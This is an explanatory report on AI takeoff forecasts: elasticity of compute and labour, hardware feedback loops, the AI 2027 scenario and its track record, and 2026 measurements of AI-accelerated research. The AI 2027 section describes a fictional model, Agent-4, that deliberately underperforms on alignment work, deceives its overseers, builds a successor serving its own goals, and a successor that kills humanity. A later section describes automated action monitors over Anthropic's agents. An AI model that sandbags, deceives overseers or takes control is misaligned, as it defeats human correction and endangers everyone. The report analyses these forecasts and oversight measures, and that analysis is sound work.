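The outcome therefore depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, as butter and margarine are for many bakers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, as ovens and bakers are, because a bakery with one oven can use only so many bakers.

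In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case would mean for a software-driven explosion. The table gives their conditions in the notation of the growth equation.

| Elasticity | Labour and computing power are | An explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | substitutes | λ above β, so r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | the middle case | λ times labour's weight above β |
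| σ below 1 | complements | β below 0 |

The last condition, a β below 0, is very hard to meet. It would mean that ideas got easier to find as software improved, so even a human staff of constant size could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so a σ below 1 would almost rule out an explosion from software alone.

The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the data show how the companies responded. With research computing measured directly, the estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and chips strong substitutes.

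They then tried a second version of the model, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest training runs. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more AI researchers would produce no extra progress unless they could also run more large experiments.

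The same spending can support opposite conclusions about whether computing power and researchers can replace each other. Suppose wages stay level, the price of computing power halves, and the largest training runs grow tenfold, so that a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Suppose also that a company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing. The price per unit of computing power fell as the company shifted spending toward it, which suggests that chips were replacing people. But the price of a full-size experiment rose, and by that measure the company spent more on something that became more expensive, presumably because people could not replace it.

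The direct measure uses better data, but the data still isn't good. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, a dollar on research for every three on training, and they had to apply that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the result badly wrong. One statistical point in the second version's favour is that taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if computing power were the right measure.

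Better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the second version. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they raise the frontier by the same proportion, so the company can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. Learning more from small experiments would help. Researchers already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. Nobody knows how much this could help, because some methods that work in small runs fail in large ones.

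Software progress could accelerate dangerously even with a bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considered a case where labour and chips are mild complements (σ of about 0.83). An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast. This rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but a year of software progress at today's pace would still take only about 12 days.

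A comment on Davidson's post later persuaded him that the simple version of this model is probably too pessimistic. The ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude. If the model were right, one of the two should have become a hard limit, but neither has. He thought this argument was weaker if the scarce input was near-frontier experiments, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two results.

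Ho and Whitfill want researchers to settle such questions with experiments, such as giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. Tests at the largest scale would need the budget of a leading company. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that experiments in the next year or two would probably study AI systems that still can't do all of the research. These systems might show diminishing returns even if later systems that can work without people would not.

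### Data and the last human tasks

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this problem by having models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research suits this approach because a system can change code, run it and see whether the result improved, whereas in biology it may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. A software-driven explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research long before they are in most other fields.

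The model also assumes that AI does all of the research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Progress could keep accelerating only if AI systems took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this is possible, but they found no good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. Based on an analysis by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, they judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion.

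### Training runs and the limits of parallel work

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain going back into research at once. Real improvements often have to wait for a training run, and the largest runs take about three months or more. In the 17-month example, every doubling from the third onward takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The model therefore assumes either that training becomes much faster or that software can keep improving rapidly without new training runs.

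It assumes even more if the doublings continue. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the gains from better chips, more chips and better software. The nine doublings in the example improve software 512-fold, just short of one such jump. The equation then predicts infinitely many further jumps within the next two months, because the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to only 19 months. As with Bostrom's model, the equation must stop matching reality before then, and how much of the acceleration would happen first depends largely on the delays.

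Even a company with unlimited researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. The equation leaves out these limits, since it assumes that any amount of labour can be useful at any moment. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of software limits how much extra labour can contribute. His alternative seems more realistic but is harder to estimate from the available data.

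Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the generation time, which differs from the doubling time. If one round takes three months and makes a system eight times as capable, the generation time is three months but the doubling time is one month. A larger gain per round shortens the doubling time but not the generation time.

Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, with time measured in units of three months. If the system improves continuously, its ability becomes infinite after three months. If it must instead wait until the end of each three-month round to add the square of its current ability, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after 15 months. The wait keeps ability finite at every date, but that would probably not reassure anyone overseeing the system during the fifth round, which multiplies its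 ability by about 1,800.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. A system can rewrite the tools around a model within seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a replacement for today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that automation would at first shorten each generation, speeding up growth. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and later it would level off as the systems approached some limit.

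Training runs may get much shorter before then. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) argues that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so companies could keep speeding them up. But a company can't get the full benefit of both faster training and stronger systems. If training became ten times as efficient, it could train a system like its current one in nine days instead of three months, or spend the whole three months training a much stronger one. Companies can also keep improving a trained model without starting again, although nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

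These limits don't make the speed manageable. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold acceleration, without an explosion, would bring as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade. He also shows that returns observed over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation, because rapid growth could soon stop and modest growth could later speed up. He therefore suggests that laboratories report their generation times, especially for their main training runs, because a rapid fall would be evidence that a barrier to explosive growth was weakening.

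### Feedback through hardware

It is reasonable to assume that the stock of chips stays constant for a year or two, but AI could also help design and build chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the mines and factories this requires.

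The software loop's main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. In the chip technology loop, factories can start to produce a new design within weeks, but it might take a year for the new chips to match the number of existing ones. The production loop is the slowest because a new factory takes years to build.

Suppose that one trip around any of the loops doubled the effective computing power available for AI. If a trip took three months, computing power would grow sixteenfold in a year. If a trip took a year, computing power would double in that time, and if a trip took three years, it would grow by about 26 percent a year. In reality the gain per trip would differ, and automation might shorten all three delays. AI would probably take over the loops from fastest to slowest, because software work is entirely digital whereas chip production needs capable robots.

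The slower loops may nevertheless be more likely to sustain acceleration. Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that the software loop would keep accelerating after full automation. They rely partly on an estimate that each doubling of research labour brings 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the software loop and also assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to software quality, so its results share the uncertainty of the growth equation.

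For software and chip technology together, the estimate rises to about 75 percent. Each doubling of research on chips has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although that research included equipment and materials as well as human thought. With chip production included, the estimate is about 90 percent, because twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the companion analysis behind these odds, calls itself a rough research note. The odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, which seem most likely to matter in the chip production loop, since it needs mines and factories.

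If a shortage of chips stopped a software-driven explosion, the hardware loops could later restart it by providing more chips for experiments, but this would take longer and be harder to hide. One company could carry out a software-driven explosion in its existing data centres, whereas a hardware-driven one would require chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea, equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, and years of visible construction. Many more governments and firms would therefore have a chance to object.

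## The AI 2027 scenario and how its forecast has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story that begins with unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Separate forecasts support the story by estimating when AI would automate programming and how long the rest of the takeoff would last.

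Not all of AI 2027's authors expected events to follow the story's dates. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and Lifland's median for the first stage was 2030. The group thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, which is compatible with thinking a later date was more likely than not.

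### From coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the takeoff into four stages. It assumes that the first stage arrives in March 2027 and that nobody gets more computing power for training afterwards. Its "speed-up" is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it.

| Stage | Median forecast | Date in the story | Speed-up | Time to next stage with human researchers alone |
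|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The first stage is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the company's best programmer but 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5 percent of its computing power. People still choose the experiments until the second stage, when a superhuman AI researcher takes over that work too. At the third stage, the AI's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median one. A superintelligence has a lead of that kind in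 every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated each gap by guessing how long people would need without AI, then dividing by the speed-up. People might take four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. That becomes almost ten months at five times the normal pace, and about two months at 25 times. Since the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 along the way, the gap comes to about five months. The 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the median to about four.

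These inputs are mostly judgment calls. The four-year estimate combines several cases, from a lack of suitable training exercises, which people might fix in two years, to a missing scientific idea, which might take five. The fivefold speed-up assumes that coding becomes about 100 times faster while researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The 25-fold figure comes mainly from AI researchers' answers to questions about hypothetical situations. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median estimate of about six and a half months for the same first gap.

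The later gaps are far less certain. The 80 percent range for how long people would need to cross the last gap is 2.4 years to a million years. Even if the coder arrives in March 2027, the 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The scenario's well-known one-year takeoff is the middle of that range. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

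### Where oversight fails

In the story, OpenBrain's oversight weakens for months before it fails at the second stage, with a model called Agent-4. In the spring of 2027, the company lets an earlier model, Agent-3, reason in long lists of numbers instead of English because this makes it more capable, but people can then no longer read its reasoning directly. By summer, most of the human researchers contribute little, and each morning they find that the AI systems have made another week's progress overnight.

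OpenBrain trains Agent-4 to succeed at difficult research and to appear honest to graders who can't always tell whether it is. Agent-4 ends up caring about success and treats the company's rules as constraints to get around. Agent-3 supervises Agent-4 but can't follow much of its reasoning.

Agent-4 does better on some alignment research when the company's researchers add random noise to its internal workings, which suggests that it has been doing the work badly on purpose. Other tests suggest that it has been thinking about deceiving people. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and DeepCent is only about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

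In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after superficial fixes. Agent-4 then designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. The successor wins the trust of the people in charge, who deploy it throughout the economy and the armed forces. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the committee slows down. Researchers cut the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, question the copies separately, establish that they have been lying and shut the model down. They bring in outside alignment researchers and return to weaker systems that reason in English. The government helps OpenBrain stay ahead of China by giving it other companies' chips. Superintelligence still arrives, in the spring of 2028, but it follows instructions, and the committee gains enormous power.

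The slowdown delays OpenBrain by only a few months. The company avoids disaster mostly by going back to AI reasoning that people can read, which it had abandoned to gain capability. But neither ending is evidence of how hard alignment is, because AI 2027 stipulates what the tests find and whether the repairs work. The scenario acknowledges that its slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

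### Criticisms of the timeline model

The assumption that the coder would arrive in March 2027 came from a separate model in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The model extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It used measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

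One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the last. titotal, a pseudonymous critic, objected that the curve then reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, whatever the starting horizon. The curve reaches a working month (167 hours), a possible threshold for full automation of coding, in about 28 months from a start of 15 minutes and in 36 months from a start of 15 seconds. Making the starting horizon sixty times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only eight months, compared with 27 if every doubling took 4.5 months.

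AI 2027 justifies the curve by arguing that going from week-long tasks to two-week tasks may require new skills, but someone who can manage a ten-year project can probably manage a twenty-year one. It also argues that a system that can do tasks of any length has to reach an infinite horizon at some point. These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't show that acceleration has begun or that 10 percent is the right amount.

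Lifland revised the model in May 2025, which lengthened his timelines somewhat. In December, the AI Futures Project replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. By August 2026, the group agreed that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would be enough and small disagreements about the curve produce vastly different dates.

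A scenario that always follows the most likely next event leaves out the occasional long delay. Suppose a project has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of taking one year and a 20 percent chance of taking five. A scenario written this way would have the project finish in five years, but only about a third of such projects would. The forecasters' later medians allowed for such delays, but readers often took the dates in AI 2027 as the forecast.

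In January 2026, HotNews.ro reported in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, citing The Guardian, that the AI 2027 forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that press coverage of the change contained substantial errors.

The same article quotes two broader critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as fiction. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, argued that AI would need many more practical skills and that the real world's "enormous inertia" would delay complete social change. Murray's point about inertia counts more against the later parts of the scenario, in which AI remakes the economy within a few years, than against the earlier parts, which happen mostly inside one company's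 data centres.

### How the authors grade themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, with 100 percent meaning on schedule, and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In August 2026, the group put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used about 75 percent in his own forecast.

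The first grading covered 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at 66 percent of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

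The authors also judged most of the story's descriptions to be on pace. For example, AI agents had become useful to programmers but remained unreliable. The authors had overestimated the leading company's lead, however, expecting it to be three to nine months and later estimating it at no more than two. In the story, China merges its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, but as far as the authors could tell in their August grading, this had not happened.

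The 65 percent figure depends on the method of averaging. Results were averaged within categories first so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate. A simple average over all 15 predictions would have been 75 percent, and the median 84 percent. The mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, were dropped in August, so part of the apparent improvement may come from counting different predictions.

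The prediction most relevant to takeoff, how much AI would speed up research, was also the hardest to grade, because the authors had to estimate the speedup themselves. They gave it a very low mark, mainly because a METR experiment published after the scenario had led them to lower their estimate for early 2025. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The authors replied that the low mark came more from the corrected starting point than from slow growth since then, and that revenue was ahead of their predictions.

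The authors wrote the predictions, chose how to combine them and judged the results, but they published the spreadsheet and reported failures that a less careful group might have left out. A grade of 75 percent for the first year or so is weak evidence about the later stages, because the scenario predicts that progress will change pace once AI does the research.

### From longer timelines to shorter ones

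At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the first grading, these dates became mid-2028 and mid-2030 after an adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff. At the time, Kokotajlo expected about a year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two.

The forecast dates have since moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, which is somewhat easier than the superhuman coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

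In August, the group added two ways of forecasting when an automated coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the second method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months. He estimated that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the true speed-up in August was only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the date becomes spring 2030.

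All three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but the group admitted that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs to suit its existing views. The new model also includes the delay from training runs before software improvements take effect, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. All now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group defines the superhuman researcher more loosely than the original scenario did, as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best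 human team without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

The main cause was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if the estimate is right, AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the August grade, which covered many other measures. The forecast moved by about three years largely because of one report, though, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had redacted the report's most important evidence.

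In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also thought forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had already described much of the acceleration.

### Definitions and beliefs about speed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI about as capable as people across most fields, but people define it differently, so forecasts of it are hard to compare. Henry Papadatos, director of the French non-profit SaferAI, thinks the term made sense when AI systems could only play games such as chess but means less now that they are fairly general, according to HotNews.ro.

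Suppose one forecaster's median date for an automated coder is 2028, and another's median date for AGI is 2050. Both forecasts could be right if the second forecaster requires AGI to outperform most professionals in every kind of desk work, because a system that automated all programming but was mediocre at legal work wouldn't qualify.

Unstated conditions can also affect the comparison. If the 2050 median assumed that AGI arrives before 2100, and the forecaster thought that 80 percent likely, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be only 40 percent, which would widen the gap. The AI Futures forecasts leave out any deliberate slowdown, and allowing for one would move their dates later and narrow the gap.

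But the AI Futures group also forecasts when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone at least as demanding in most respects. In August, Kokotajlo's median for it was less than two and a half years away, about two decades earlier than the imagined 2050 forecast. Different definitions would explain little of that gap, so most of it would have to come from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises one case for slower progress, by Ramez Naam. He argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, and that because of diminishing returns, each gain in ability should speed up research by less.

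The definitions also matter less to people who expect AI to accelerate research sharply, because they will put the automated coder and AGI only a year or two apart. Others may put them decades apart.

The original takeoff forecast shows how large this effect can be. It includes median estimates of how long each step would take human researchers. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 but AI never sped up research, adding those medians would give a superhuman AI researcher in about 2031, a superintelligent one in about 2050 and superintelligence in about 2145. These dates are rough because the sum of medians isn't generally the median of the total. But a sceptic who accepted the forecast's starting point and its estimates of how hard each step is could still expect a takeoff of more than a century if they thought AI wouldn't speed up research.

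## What Anthropic and OpenAI measured in their own research in 2026

Forecasts of takeoff depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the companies doing that research can observe most directly. During 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published measurements of their own work. Both companies chose what to measure and took the measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for many of the ratings.

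### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Merging code means adding it to the shared version that a company uses. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines came from older automatic tools. But it is a poor measure of how much faster development has become, because automating coding saves a lot of time only if coding was what took most of the time.

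Anthropic also gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI system, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

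Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It doesn't mean that the company can train its real models 52 times as fast. The number is more useful for comparing models with one another, and with people, on the same task. The speedups also can't keep rising indefinitely, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

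The test also sets the goal in advance, whereas a researcher has to decide what is worth trying. To study that kind of judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

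These numbers overstate the models' ability because the test compared their suggestions with the researcher's choices only at moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

In a more ambitious trial, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. Anthropic scored methods by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing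 power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the agents had not solved the original problem.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's AI research on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most for the results. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

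Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. A model could easily misjudge how much direction a person had given, especially if they gave it in an unrecorded conversation.

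The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If every pupil in a class goes from 55 marks to 65 and the pass mark is 60, the pass rate jumps from zero to 100 percent, although each pupil gained only 10 marks. Similarly, modest improvements across many tasks could have moved a lot of work from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

Anthropic's agents do more work than people can closely supervise. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, of which about 50 reached a person. These figures can't show how much bad behaviour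 both systems missed.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check more of this. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to its own employees'.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it now has an "automated research intern" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The system can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to deploy a system.

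The intern still needs a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Because this figure excludes failures, the share of all tasks completed without help is lower. For example, if agents succeeded at 70 out of 100 such tasks and people intervened in 40 of the 70, the agents would have completed only 30 of the 100 without help. However, an intervention could be anything from giving a brief hint to rescuing a failing task, and human interns also need both kinds of help.

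Several of OpenAI's other figures measure how much its researchers use agents, which is easier to count than what the agents achieve. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every working day of human work. This ratio measures time, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of research output. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug that a person could fix in ten minutes adds a full day to the total.

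The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI per day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, noticed that this figure had been around $150 until it climbed steeply in late July. He guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive model could raise spending even if people didn't use agents more.

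OpenAI also found that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since January 2025, when it started counting. But the company also had more computing power by then, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did.

### METR's time horizon

METR tests systems from different companies on the same tasks, so its time horizon is easier to compare than the companies' own measures. It first times skilled people on the tasks, most of which involve software, and then has an AI system attempt them. The system usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. For example, a system that succeeds at 90 percent of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and few day-long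 ones has a time horizon of two hours.

The system might take ten minutes or all night to do a task that takes a person two hours. It would also fail at half of such tasks, which would be poor performance for an employee.

Claude Opus 3 had a METR time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven months in the earlier trend. The trend looks the same if METR requires an 80 percent success rate. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 455* that METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought it reasonable to expect a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026.

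The faster trend isn't good evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development. Going from four minutes to an hour and a half took about 4.5 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. Going from there to 12 hours took three doublings, or one every four months. On these figures, progress was faster before Claude Code existed. Three models are too few to show that progress slowed afterwards, but they don't show that it sped up either.

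METR estimated that the next model, Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would fall to half. Adding longer tasks is slow, since a skilled person working 40 hours a week needs two and a half weeks to complete a 100-hour task once.

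### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose coding takes 40 days of a 100-day research project, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 4 days, but everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 days and goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast.

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began writing more code than people could easily review, which made human review a new bottleneck.

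Anthropic reported larger gains in coding output than in the speed of its research. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain in productivity. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

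Outside estimates from earlier in the year were also modest. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.4 at the start of 2026. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

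Some of the additional output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes didn't speed up the development of its next model by four years.

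The overall speed-up can still grow quickly if AI takes over more of the process. If AI did 80 percent of the 100-day project ten times as fast, it would take 28 days, and research would go about 3.6 times as fast. The share of work that Claude leads therefore matters more than the amount of code it writes.

If METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is correct, the company's research sped up considerably within a few months of the August report. The two judgments aren't perfectly comparable, because one compares research with and without AI and the other compares present research with past research.

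A lasting acceleration should also appear in AI systems' abilities. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Earlier models that didn't reason at length before answering had gained 6 points a year. Progress therefore sped up when reasoning models arrived, but it has not accelerated further since.

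Tests of complete research projects also suggest that agents do less well when the goal is open-ended. In two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents worked on questions that human researchers had already studied, and those researchers rejected the agents' results both times. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, but they fit Ramez Naam's view that AI can so far automate only short pieces of research. OpenAI's record of interventions in longer tasks also fits this view.

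### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

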